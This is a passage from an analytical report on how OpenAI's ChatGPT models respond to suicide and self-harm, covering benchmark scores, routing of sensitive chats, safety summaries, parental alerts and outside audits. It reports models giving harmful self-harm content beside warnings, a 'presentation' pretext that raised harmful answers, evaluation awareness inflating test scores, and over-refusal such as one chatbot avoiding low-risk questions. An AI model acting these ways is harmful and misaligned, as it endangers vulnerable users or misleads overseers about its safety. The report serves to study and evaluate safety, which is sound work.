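The November 2025 card reports scores for three successive Instant models on the same tests. On intent, the August model, the October model and GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.893, 0.893 and 0.909. On instructions, they scored 0.858, 0.943 and 0.950. Most of the improvement was the October model's gain on instructions. When the prompt included an image, scores fell from 0.983 to 0.975 and then 0.960. OpenAI considered the GPT-5.1 models generally on par with their predecessors on image tests, but acknowledged that the reasoning model did worse on self-harm prompts.

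Later results do not continue this series. In the "self-harm (standard)" row of the GPT-5.5 card, the models' scores range from 0.926 to 0.987. OpenAI judges GPT-5.5 on par with GPT-5.4 Thinking overall and says that most of the declines are not statistically significant. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi saw no improvement in the scores for mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm, and noted that these tests only check whether the model broke the rules.

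Scores this high make it hard to tell whether a model is still improving. An increase from 0.96 to 0.98 halves the failure rate, but in a test of 200 conversations it is a difference of only four answers.

As a third kind of measurement, OpenAI used de-identified conversations to estimate how often GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking produce disallowed content on prompts that resemble ordinary traffic. The result should be close to the rate in everyday use, so this method avoids the main weakness of the hard tests. Rarity is still a problem, because at a rate of 0.05%, a random sample of 100,000 messages would include only about 50 with signs of suicidal ideation or intent.

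OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant System Card* compares GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, mainly with GPT-5.3 Instant, because there was never a GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI found the two largely comparable on the simulated conversations. It also reviewed live experiments and did not observe an increase in undesirable answers about self-harm. The live result makes a large deterioration unlikely, but a small one could have gone undetected, given how wide the error bars were in the GPT-5.1 experiments.

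In its safety overview, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship, responds more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from live traffic and from people who deliberately tried to make it fail. It says that Astra also refuses fewer harmless requests, and that the improvement extends to severe cases where the danger is apparent only from the context. The last point is relevant to suicide because people in danger often do not say so outright. But the claim covers harmful requests in general, so responses about self-harm could have improved by more or less than the rest.

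OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. Six days later it expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It also told readers to take into account its findings on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is being tested. OpenAI was not writing about self-harm, but the same concern applies to simulated conversations about suicide. If a model can tell a simulated user from a real one, a score of 99% may overstate how well it responds to real users.

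### MentalHealthBench

On 23 September 2026 OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, an open benchmark that it says it developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). OpenAI argues that most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies and judged answers by broad criteria fixed in advance. It wanted its own test to cover the full range of conversations, including everyday stress and relationship problems.

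Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* describes a benchmark of 1,215 synthetic conversations, which OpenAI wrote to resemble general patterns of use without copying anyone's chats. The simulated users include adults, teenagers aged 13 to 17, carers and clinicians. Of the conversations, 53.5% are non-acute, 18.2% are serious and 28.3% (about 344) are emergencies.

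Each conversation has its own marking scheme. Two experts independently wrote criteria for a good answer, and a third reviewed them. Each helpful or harmful behaviour carries between −10 and 10 points, depending on its clinical importance. Unlike a pass-or-fail score, the scheme can deduct a few points for a minor omission and many for something dangerous. It also gives points for asking about the user's situation, which the not_unsafe score does not.

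OpenAI had each model respond to every conversation four times, which reduces the effect of chance. It found that models had improved but still had trouble asking for the right context and judging how urgent a situation was. Both skills matter when a user hints at suicide without mentioning it.

The grader was GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Diario TI concludes that the scores are not an independent clinical validation, because OpenAI designed the benchmark, chose the grader and published the results. A grader may also give higher scores to answers that resemble those of its own model family, which would put other companies' chatbots at a disadvantage. Because the benchmark is open, other researchers can run it with a different grader and see whether the ranking changes.

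OpenAI also cautions that the mix of topics does not reflect how often they come up in ChatGPT, so these scores, like those from October 2025, do not show how often models fail in everyday use. More than half of the conversations are non-acute, so a model's overall score could rise even if its answers in emergencies got no better.

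## Routing sensitive chats to other models

In September 2025, OpenAI began routing some ChatGPT messages from the user's chosen model to another when its system detected signs of distress. A user in distress can therefore get answers from two models in the same chat, but OpenAI's hard tests score only one model at a time. Whether routing helps depends on how often the system detects distress and whether the second model answers better than the first.

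### The path of a message

OpenAI outlined the mechanism in its plan of 2 September, and Nick Turley added a few details in a statement that Willison (2025) reposted. When a user sends a message, an automated system checks for signs such as acute distress. If it finds any, the router passes that message to a different model, which writes the reply; otherwise, the model the user selected answers. Routing works message by message, so the next message presumably goes through the same check, and the chat returns to the selected model once the check finds nothing.

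Each switch lasts for one message, so it matters a lot how much of the earlier chat the router takes into account. Someone might tell ChatGPT that they mean to end their life and, a few messages later, ask a question that would look ordinary coming from anyone else. A router that relied mainly on the newest message would send that question to the original model, even though the person's stated intent makes it dangerous. OpenAI says the router chooses a model "based on the conversation context", but doesn't say how far back that context goes.

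OpenAI has not published the threshold for switching a message to another model, the share of messages it switches, or the precision and recall of the check. It also hasn't said whether the router relies on the classifier behind the 0.15% figure. In the September plan, OpenAI gave acute distress as one example of a sensitive conversation. Turley later spoke of "sensitive and emotional topics", which The Decoder treated as an extension of the original purpose. Turley's description covers far more people than acute distress does, since someone writing a eulogy for their father is discussing an emotional topic without being in acute distress.

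Outsiders' knowledge of what triggers the switch comes from users. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by a pseudonymous user (Lex, 2025), examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT, along with technical data showing which model wrote each answer. Some answers came from "gpt-5-chat-safety", a model OpenAI had not documented. The messages that triggered the switch included an affectionate remark to the persona Lex had given ChatGPT and a question about how the persona's views differed from the language model's. In one pair, GPT-5 answered a bare request to condense the last reply, but the safety model answered when the same request included some praise and the persona's name.

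This evidence is thin, though Lex calls it irrefutable. Forty-eight exchanges with one persona cannot establish an error rate, and earlier messages may have influenced each switch. None of the quoted examples involves distress, so the analysis cannot show how often the router missed someone in danger. Still, the analysis makes it plausible that the router reacted to emotional language in general in late September, while OpenAI was still testing the system.

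In *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a subscriber reported that after a long chat, ChatGPT switched to a restricted version of GPT-5 and stayed there, whatever the user selected or talked about. This is one person's report and contradicts Turley's account. But if the same worrying passage earlier in a long chat kept triggering the check, the result would look much like a lock to the user.

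### Where the messages went

In the September plan the destination was a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking. Turley's description was already looser: "a reasoning model or GPT-5".

On 3 October OpenAI began routing sensitive chats to the updated GPT-5 Instant instead, which, according to its release note, performed "just as well as GPT-5 Thinking" on these questions. The change applied to users who had selected a non-reasoning model or GPT-5 Auto, the setting that lets the router choose. OpenAI announced no change for people who had selected a reasoning model, so their chats presumably stayed with that model.

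When someone using GPT-4o sent a sensitive message, ChatGPT still switched to another model, whereas on Auto the router would keep the message on the model that already handled ordinary chat. So OpenAI's statement on 27 October that it had re-routed sensitive conversations "originating from other models to safer models" mainly concerned people who had chosen a model older than GPT-5.

In November 2025, after GPT-5.1 came out, users told OpenAI that answers they had requested from GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 were labeled "retried with 5.1 thinking mini", according to The Decoder. If they were right, ChatGPT was again sending some messages to a reasoning model, this time one for which OpenAI gave no scores in the GPT-5.1 system card.

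On 11 December OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning models for users on its Free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. That change concerned complicated questions, and it is unclear whether it affected messages about distress. In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, one of the main models that the router had been moving people away from.

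According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, paying users could turn automatic switching between Instant and Thinking on or off from March 2026, and in June OpenAI moved the control to the general settings. OpenAI describes the setting in terms of how much reasoning a question needs, not safety, so turning it off may have no effect on sensitive messages. When OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ordinary chats in October 2026, it did not say in the launch note which model would answer sensitive messages. The note of 3 October 2025 seems to be its last clear public statement on which model does so.

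### Whether the reasoning model was the better choice

In September, OpenAI justified using reasoning models by saying they spend more time on context and are trained with a method it calls deliberative alignment. In its tests, models trained this way followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

The GPT-5.1 system card of November 2025 reports results for GPT-5 Thinking and both versions of GPT-5 Instant on the same hard tests, so the models can be compared. The table gives their not_unsafe scores.

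| Test | August model | October model | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm: intent | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.959 |
| Self-harm: instructions | 0.858 | 0.943 | 0.979 |
| Self-harm: text with an image | 0.983 | 0.975 | 0.976 |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 0.251 | 0.944 | 0.466 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.688 | 0.986 | 0.812 |
| Jailbreaks (all topics) | 0.683 | 0.850 | 0.974 |

In September, the alternative to GPT-5 Thinking was the August model, which scored lower in every test category except images, where the two were nearly level. OpenAI's reasoning for routing sensitive chats to GPT-5 Thinking was sound then, though the model's answers about psychosis still failed this test more than half the time.

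The 3 October claim is harder to defend. The October model did far better than GPT-5 Thinking on psychosis and mania, with a failure rate of 5.6% against 53.4%. But it did worse on suicide, failing 10.7% of the intent test against 4.1% and 5.7% of the instructions test against 2.1%, more than two and a half times GPT-5 Thinking's rate on both. "Just as well" doesn't describe the suicide results, though it might describe an average over all kinds of distress.

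The suicide gap is less certain than the psychosis gap, which at 48 percentage points is far too large to be chance. If the intent test has about 121 conversations, the smallest number that fits the scores, GPT-5 Thinking failed five and the October model failed 13. That difference is at the edge of what chance could produce. OpenAI had also given the October model a higher intent score, 0.933, two weeks earlier.

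The best destination therefore depended on the kind of distress. OpenAI's prevalence figures imply that, ignoring overlaps, every 900 sensitive messages would include roughly 500 with signs of suicidal thoughts, 100 with signs of psychosis or mania, and 300 with signs of emotional reliance. Using the intent score for the first group, GPT-5 Thinking would give about 130 bad answers and the October model about 63. Sending the suicidal messages to GPT-5 Thinking and the rest to the October model would reduce the total to about 30. These estimates use failure rates from hard tests and count all failures equally, though some are more serious than others. But they show how OpenAI could have been right to prefer GPT-5 Instant as a single destination, even if that made the answers to suicidal users worse.

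Splitting the routing by kind of distress would also produce errors, because the router would have to tell the kinds apart and some people show several at once. For example, a person who believes that voices are ordering them to die belongs in both groups.

Unlike routing, improving the default model also helps people whose distress the system misses. Under the September arrangement, the router sent the requests for instructions that it caught to GPT-5 Thinking, which failed 2.1% of the time on OpenAI's test, and left the rest with the August model, which failed 14.2% of the time. After 3 October, both groups went to the October model, which failed 5.7% of the time. The older arrangement was better on this test only if the router caught more than about 70% of such requests, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it did.

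The low psychosis score does not mean that reasoning is a handicap in such conversations, because GPT-5 Thinking was an older model and OpenAI had just trained the October model on its new taxonomies. The choice of model mattered less by December, when the scores in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) were much closer together. On psychosis and mania, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.915 and GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.995. On self-harm, now reported in a single row, the reasoning model was still slightly ahead, at 0.963 against 0.938.

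### Objections from users

Many of the people whose messages OpenAI re-routed said they had not been in distress, and some were paying for the model they had lost. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* quotes one who wrote that "Adults deserve to choose the model that fits their workflow, context, and risk tolerance". At the time, users could not turn the switching off or easily tell when it happened.

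Users complained again in November, when OpenAI invited questions about GPT-5.1 on Reddit. The thread drew more than 1,200 comments, most of them sharply critical, and The Decoder found that the router was the biggest grievance. Users said that venting about work, or violence in a Dungeons & Dragons story, had triggered it. Some who described themselves as neurodivergent or under stress said they had relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts and now found it erratic. Others asked OpenAI to let paying customers disable the router.

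Turley replied in September that the system was meant to handle these topics "with extra care" and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. In November OpenAI acknowledged that it had "a lot of feedback to work on", but it answered few of the questions and did not promise a way to turn the routing off. The Decoder points out that people who comment on OpenAI's subreddit are unusually engaged, and that most ChatGPT users never choose a model.

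The argument against letting users turn routing off is that the people most attached to an older model may include those it serves worst. Many of the complainants wanted GPT-4o back, and it is the model at issue in the Raines' lawsuit. But this does not justify switching models without telling users. A visible notice on each re-routed answer would reduce safety only slightly. Users reported seeing labels in November, which suggests that OpenAI had added a notice by then in at least some cases. Telling users only when they ask is less reliable, because they must first suspect a switch and because ChatGPT can be wrong about its own features.

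### What a missed case and a false alarm cost

If the router misses a person in danger, the model that person selected answers. The harm depends on how much worse that model is than the one the router would have picked. The difference could be large for someone using GPT-4o, but after 3 October it was close to nothing for someone using Auto, since GPT-5 Instant would have answered either way.

A false alarm does much less harm than a missed warning sign, perhaps a colder answer or an interrupted story, but there are far more chances for one. If 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal ideation or intent and the router wrongly switched 1% of the others, it would make about 20 false switches for every message with such signs. If the errors were independent, the average user would have about a 23% chance of at least one false switch a week. Even a fairly accurate router would therefore be likely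 to draw complaints like those on Reddit.

They could also be the result of a deliberate choice. Switching is worthwhile whenever

p × m > (1 − p) × f

where p is the probability that the person is in danger, m is the cost of a missed case and f the cost of a false alarm. If a missed case is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, OpenAI should switch any message with a probability above about 1%, although up to 99 of every 100 messages near that threshold would be harmless.

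The calculation leaves out what people learn from false alarms. If emotional language brings a stiffer reply, people may stop using it, and then the router has less to detect when they are in danger. Varadarajan and colleagues found that people with more severe conditions were less keen on escalation, which makes this a reasonable worry, but nobody seems to have measured this effect for routing.

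### Safety summaries

A router that checks only the current chat misses anything the user wrote in an earlier one. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. If the user later asks something that would look harmless on its own, ChatGPT can take the notes into account and calm the situation, withhold details or suggest something safer.

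OpenAI says that it keeps the summaries for a limited time, uses them only for serious safety concerns and does not treat them as general memory. Psychiatrists and psychologists from its physician network advised on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to include and how long to keep using it. So far the work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI describes how the model that writes the answer uses the summaries, but does not say whether the router also uses them.

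For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI reported improvements of 50% within long single conversations and 39% across separate conversations. Only the second could be due to the summaries, because a single conversation has no earlier chat to summarise. The 50% improvement probably reflects the new training and policies that OpenAI introduced at the same time. For harm to others, the improvement was larger across conversations (52%) than within one (16%). All four figures come from OpenAI's own tests of difficult cases.

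OpenAI also graded the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. If the marks were whole numbers from 1 to 5, between about one in six and two in three summaries scored below 5 for accuracy. Many of the errors may be trivial, but an error in a summary can affect later conversations. If a summary wrongly described a novelist's draft as a confession, ChatGPT could go on to treat the writer as a suicide risk.

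To check for side effects, OpenAI compared everyday answers with and without the summaries and found that users had no meaningful preference. This is reassuring for most people, but a harder test would use ordinary chats from people who once wrote about suicide and have since recovered. ChatGPT could misread their innocent questions because of an old summary. OpenAI published no separate result for that group and did not say whether users can see, correct or delete what a summary contains about them.

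### Trusted Contact

Routing and summaries change only what ChatGPT writes. A week before OpenAI described the summaries, it began offering adults a way to involve another person. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the feature as an extension of the alerts the company already sent to parents.

A user names one adult as a contact in the settings, and that person has a week to accept. If OpenAI's automated system later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case. If they share the concern, the contact gets a brief email, text message or in-app notice that self-harm came up, with advice on how to check in but no details from the chat. OpenAI aims to complete the review in under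 an hour.

Human review makes sense because a false alarm is much more serious here than in routing, since it tells a friend or relative something private and possibly untrue. The review also limits how many people the feature can serve. If 1% of the 1.2 million people in the 0.15% estimate had named a contact, and the system flagged all of them, reviewers would have 12,000 cases a week, or about 70 an hour around the clock. The real number depends on how serious a case must be and how many people have signed up. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no figures.

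NPR's own search suggests that many users do not know Trusted Contact exists. The reporter, her editor and several other users they asked had never seen a notice about it. A producer who opened a new account didn't see one either. When she asked ChatGPT about the feature in voice mode, it first said she might be thinking of another app, and acknowledged the feature only after the reporter corrected it. OpenAI said that Trusted Contact did not yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who show suicidal thoughts and significant distress while typing.

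Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the contact feature to everyone before an emergency. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention non-profit, found the steps simple but thought they might be harder to follow for someone very upset. In focus groups she held earlier that year, people who had experienced suicidal thoughts asked for this kind of contact, whom they could choose while thinking clearly.

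Those people already had others to turn to. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist at the University of Alabama, doubted that a chatbot's prompt would persuade someone who had never told anyone, because people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden. Not wanting to burden others was also the most common reason Varadarajan and colleagues' participants gave for turning to AI, so some of the people who confide in ChatGPT may be the least willing to name a contact. Lockman still thought the feature could help some users, but she wanted research on its effects before believing it saves lives.

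## What outside tests of the updated models found

Outsiders cannot rerun OpenAI's own tests, but since October 2025 campaigners, journalists, companies and university researchers have tested its models with their own prompts. Some used ChatGPT as an ordinary user would, which tests the whole product, including its classifiers and router. Others used the application programming interface (API), which lets software developers send messages directly to a model. The API leaves out ChatGPT's system prompt (the hidden instructions that a company adds to every chat) and many of its safeguards, so a ChatGPT user might not have seen the same bad answers.

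### Requests for harmful information

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against harmful online content, published the first large test, which found GPT-5 more harmful than GPT-4o (MLex, *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says*, 14 October 2025). The researchers sent each model 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. They judged 63 of GPT-5's answers (53%) and 52 of GPT-4o's (43%) harmful (Quinn, *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*). GPT-5 also encouraged the user to continue in 99% of cases, against 9% for GPT-4o.

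A gap of 11 answers in 120 could be chance. If the answers are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3 percentage points fewer harmful answers to 22 points more. The gap between 99% and 9% is far too large to be chance, but it is harder to interpret because an offer to talk about the user's feelings and an offer to expand on something dangerous would probably both count as encouragement.

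CCDH blamed a change in training that OpenAI calls safe completion. Instead of refusing a risky request outright, GPT-5 tries to give the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits. CCDH found that GPT-5 often put warnings next to the harmful content.

OpenAI objected that CCDH had tested the API and an earlier version of the model. If so, the results apply to the version of GPT-5 that the October update was meant to improve, and they neither support nor contradict the 65% fall. They appear to conflict with OpenAI's August claim that GPT-5 gave non-ideal answers in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o, but both can be true because asking for dangerous information is different from describing an emergency.

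The objection about the API is weaker because CCDH also tested the app. For CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers opened a ChatGPT account as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations on 16 September 2025, sometimes saying that they were preparing a presentation. ChatGPT's answers included fictional suicide notes. The researchers reported the 20 most harmful answers through OpenAI's web form for users in the European Union. Within two weeks, OpenAI had replied once, without saying which report it was answering. The test doesn't show how often ChatGPT fails, because the researchers picked out the worst answers, but ChatGPT's extra safeguards did not block this material in September.

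The Guardian then sent a few prompts to the October model. The answers included crisis resources alongside information that ChatGPT should have withheld, much as CCDH had described. A test that only checks for a crisis line would pass these answers. A few prompts can show that a failure still happens but not how often. OpenAI's own scores already implied that the October model failed about one in ten hard requests for instructions.

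### The same prompts on later models

In January 2026, researchers reran CCDH's prompts on newer models. The current version of their study, *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), covers four published test sets and compares Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, with six general-purpose models. The researchers sent each of CCDH's prompts 100 times through the API, without a system prompt, and a language model judged the answers. They then told the model being tested that the request was for a presentation, and had its next answer judged too.

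The first two columns of figures cover CCDH's ten prompts on suicide and self-harm. The last column comes from another test set and shows how often each model directly answered five questions about suicide that clinicians had rated high-risk.

| Model | Harmful answers | Harmful answers after the presentation claim | Direct answers to high-risk questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12% | 13% | 34% |
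| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 54% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 23% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13% | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8% | 11% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 58% | 2% |
| Ash | 0.4% | 10% | 0% |

On both sets of questions, GPT-5.1 did much worse than GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 recovered only part of the loss. These results are a reason not to assume that each new version is safer, but they rest on very few prompts. If a model treats a given prompt the same way every time, the difference between 12% and 44% is about three of the ten prompts. Repeating a prompt 100 times makes the result for that prompt more certain but doesn't show how the model would respond to others.

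The study also didn't test the October model. Stamatis and colleagues used each model's default reasoning effort, which suggests that their GPT-5 was a reasoning model, not GPT-5 Instant. Defaults can differ between versions, so the settings may explain part of the change from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1.

GPT-5 also gave harmful answers much less often in their tests than in CCDH's. Averaged over suicide, eating disorders and drugs, 20% of its answers were harmful, or 31% after the presentation claim, compared with the 53% CCDH reported. The two tests may have used different versions of the model, different graders or different definitions of "harmful". All the models scored close to 100% on the remaining two test sets, which consist of blatantly unsafe requests and of jailbreaks spread over several messages, so how safe a model appears can depend heavily on the test prompts.

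Four of the study's six authors, including the first, work for Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash. This matters most for the comparison between Ash and the other systems, since the company has less obvious reason to care how OpenAI's three models rank against each other. Ash's low scores also have a drawback, because it directly answered only about 5% of the questions that clinicians considered very low-risk, such as requests for national statistics. The researchers acknowledge that this could reflect indiscriminate avoidance, and that directness is not in itself a measure of safety.

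### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

Stamatis and colleagues then examined how Ash behaved with real users. They randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from people who had agreed to share their data for research. They used a language model to check each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. It flagged 800 conversations, 456 of which Ash's own safety classifier had also flagged. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed 80 as real cases.

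In 77 of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, Ash had still given crisis resources because the conversational model detected the risk. The three failures all involved self-injury without suicidal intent. The reported failure rate is 0.38%, or three in 800, but the 800 include hundreds of conversations that the classifier had already caught and 264 that turned out to be harmless. Among the 80 missed cases, the failure rate was just under 4%. The classifier missed at least 15% of the real cases the language model found.

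Clinicians also read 600 random conversations, without knowing how the software had labelled them, to look for cases that every automated check had missed. Six contained real signs of risk, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. The researchers calculate that undetected failures occur in at most 0.5% of all conversations. But only 1% of the sample involved real risk, and six successes out of six are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 40% in such cases.

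The audit also provides error rates of a kind OpenAI has not published. Of the 600 conversations, 594 were harmless, and the language model used for flagging wrongly flagged five of them, a specificity of 99.2%. Only 55% of the conversations it flagged were real cases. If it were equally accurate in a population where 0.15% of conversations were real cases, it would raise five or six false alarms for each real case.

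The results are not direct evidence about ChatGPT, which has a different model, different safeguards and users who mostly come for other reasons. One case shows why indirect signs are hard to catch. An Ash user invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of risk. The classifier did not flag later messages in the code, but the model, which had the explanation from earlier in the conversation, offered crisis resources.

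### Clinicians in the role of the user

Clinical psychologists have also tested ChatGPT by posing as patients. King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK worked with the Guardian on one such test, published on 30 November 2025. According to Macao News (2025), the testers used the free version of ChatGPT and played characters including a suicidal teenager, a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder and a person with symptoms of psychosis. ChatGPT responded well to milder conditions, but in serious cases it missed risky behaviour and failed to challenge delusions. The OECD's *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025), an entry in a register of AI-related harm, adds that ChatGPT affirmed delusions and encouraged dangerous behaviour.

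OpenAI began replacing the October model on 12 November, so the psychologists may have tested that model, its successor or both. The reported failures mainly concern psychosis, and role plays with a few characters cannot show how often such failures occur. In eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds*, OpenAI cites the improvements, clinical advice and routing it described in October but does not address the psychologists' examples. ChatGPT could have improved by 65% on average and still have given every answer they criticised.

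A larger test of this type followed in May 2026. Mpathic, a Seattle company, had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, and used them to test six major models. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score, while GPT-5.2 "stood out for consistently avoiding harmful responses". That is hard to reconcile with the 29% of harmful answers that Stamatis and colleagues found for the same model. However, mpathic tested long conversations about despair rather than one-line requests for information, and it scores helpful behaviour as well as harm. The two companies also have opposite interests, since Slingshot AI competes with general chatbots for users, while the leading AI companies pay mpathic for advice on improving theirs.

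A study by researchers at City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, according to a Digital Trends article citing the Wall Street Journal. This supports mpathic's view of GPT-5.2, but the article gives no separate result for suicide. It also reports that Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. Both findings suggest progress after 2025, though mainly on problems that only overlap with suicide risk.

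### Crisis referrals on teenagers' accounts

The most extensive test of the app itself came from Common Sense Media, the non-profit whose survey of teenagers and AI companions appeared earlier. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for accounts known or suspected to belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. For the non-profit's report, also titled *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch (13 July to 17 August) and the rest after it (25 August to 28 September). The organisation rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

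The mental health part of the test had 390 different prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them warranted a crisis resource. Before and after the launch, testers sent these from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent.

| Share of answers to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
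| Referred to a specific health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any of the resources counted | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language | 88% | 78% |

Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals after the launch, counting many conditions together. On suicide and self-harm, 88% of answers gave some resource both before and after the launch, so ChatGPT missed about one in eight. The share of answers on this topic that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. Hotline mentions fell most on depression, from 63% of answers to 3%.

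ChatGPT also almost stopped asking questions. Before the launch, nearly every answer to the 201 prompts contained at least one question, often about whether the teenager was in immediate danger. Afterwards, 13% did. This is a serious loss by the standard in the VERA-MH guide, under which a chatbot that detects possible risk should ask directly about safety. Answers were about half as long as before but harder to read. On matched prompts, the reading level rose from eighth grade to roughly tenth grade.

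The clinical reviewers judged much of the content sound and in some areas better than in the summer, and ChatGPT more often referred teenagers to an adult. But it also offered a crisis resource in 27 of 30 answers about ADHD where the experts thought none was needed, so increasing the number of hotline mentions alone would not fix the problem.

Common Sense Media notes that it ran its two rounds of tests at different times, so any change to the underlying model between July and September would look like an effect of the new teen settings. It also notes that it tested only from the San Francisco Bay Area, left out voice mode and group chats, and did not calculate how often its graders agreed. The drop in hotline mentions is probably not due to chance alone, but the fall from 77% to 74% for any resource easily could be.

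### Alerts to parents

Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive an alert when OpenAI detects a high-risk situation. Common Sense Media's testers investigated what triggers an alert by opening more than a dozen new free accounts, linking each to a parent and posing as four teenagers: one who was suicidal, one who was injuring herself and two who had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and were explicit from the first few exchanges. No parent received an alert, although OpenAI aims to send one within an hour.

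Alerts did arrive on two accounts that the testers had used for weeks. One had received 990 prompts before the launch, 541 of which warranted a crisis resource. It produced two alerts, one three hours after the first disclosure of a crisis and the other three days after it. The other account received 450 prompts after the launch and also produced two alerts, each within an hour of the testing on that subject. None of the later alerts gave the time of the conversation that triggered it.

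Common Sense Media infers from this that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a disclosure is. When it sent OpenAI a draft to check for factual errors, OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. OpenAI later added this to its help pages. Common Sense Media then found that some of its new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stood by its interpretation.

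The correction weakens the test considerably. A conversation held in the first three hours could not have set off an alert. Common Sense Media does not say how many accounts were past that point when their conversations took place, so the number of real failures is unknown. The four alerts also can't show that history is the cause, because the accounts that produced them had older links and paid plans, while the accounts that produced none were free. The suicide alert that Common Sense Media reproduces refers to "a prompt" from the child, which fits a single message at least as well as a gradual build-up.

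Even with the correction, OpenAI's alert system is open to criticism. If any of the longer-linked accounts produced no alert after explicit talk of suicide, the system missed what parents would expect it to catch. Parents who link an account because they are already worried get no alerts for the first few hours, and OpenAI's help page did not explain this delay until the test. Common Sense Media found that some mental health apps for teenagers phone a parent within 15 minutes of such a disclosure.

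### When the user declines help

Most tests end once the chatbot has recommended a crisis line. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, examined what happens next. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots through the API, without a system prompt. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts at one of three levels of severity, based on the Columbia scale. The user declined each time the chatbot recommended outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

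All the chatbots recommended outside help, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in their first reply to the disclosure. They differed in how long they kept recommending it. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after the first refusal. Five of the models came from OpenAI, including the one that serves ChatGPT's free users.

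| OpenAI model | Conversations still recommending help after ten refusals | Conversations recommending help again after the change of subject | Replies asking about safety after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's default model | 0% | 34% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 79% | 60% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26% | 83% | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66% | 89% | 91% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% | 55% | 54% |

In both OpenAI lines, the newer version kept urging outside help through about half as many refusals as the older one. This isn't obviously worse, since a person who has said no five times may stop writing if the chatbot repeats the same phone number. Nepal and colleagues say that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be, but they are more critical of how the chatbots persisted. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the person from seeking it, a central step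 taught to lay people in suicide-prevention training.

More troubling, fewer than 2% of the default model's replies included a question about the user's safety after the user changed the subject to medieval history, down from 98% while the user was declining help. In a third of the conversations, the user had just declared an intention to die. Much of what ChatGPT's users see depends on this model, though the app may add instructions and safeguards that the API test left out.

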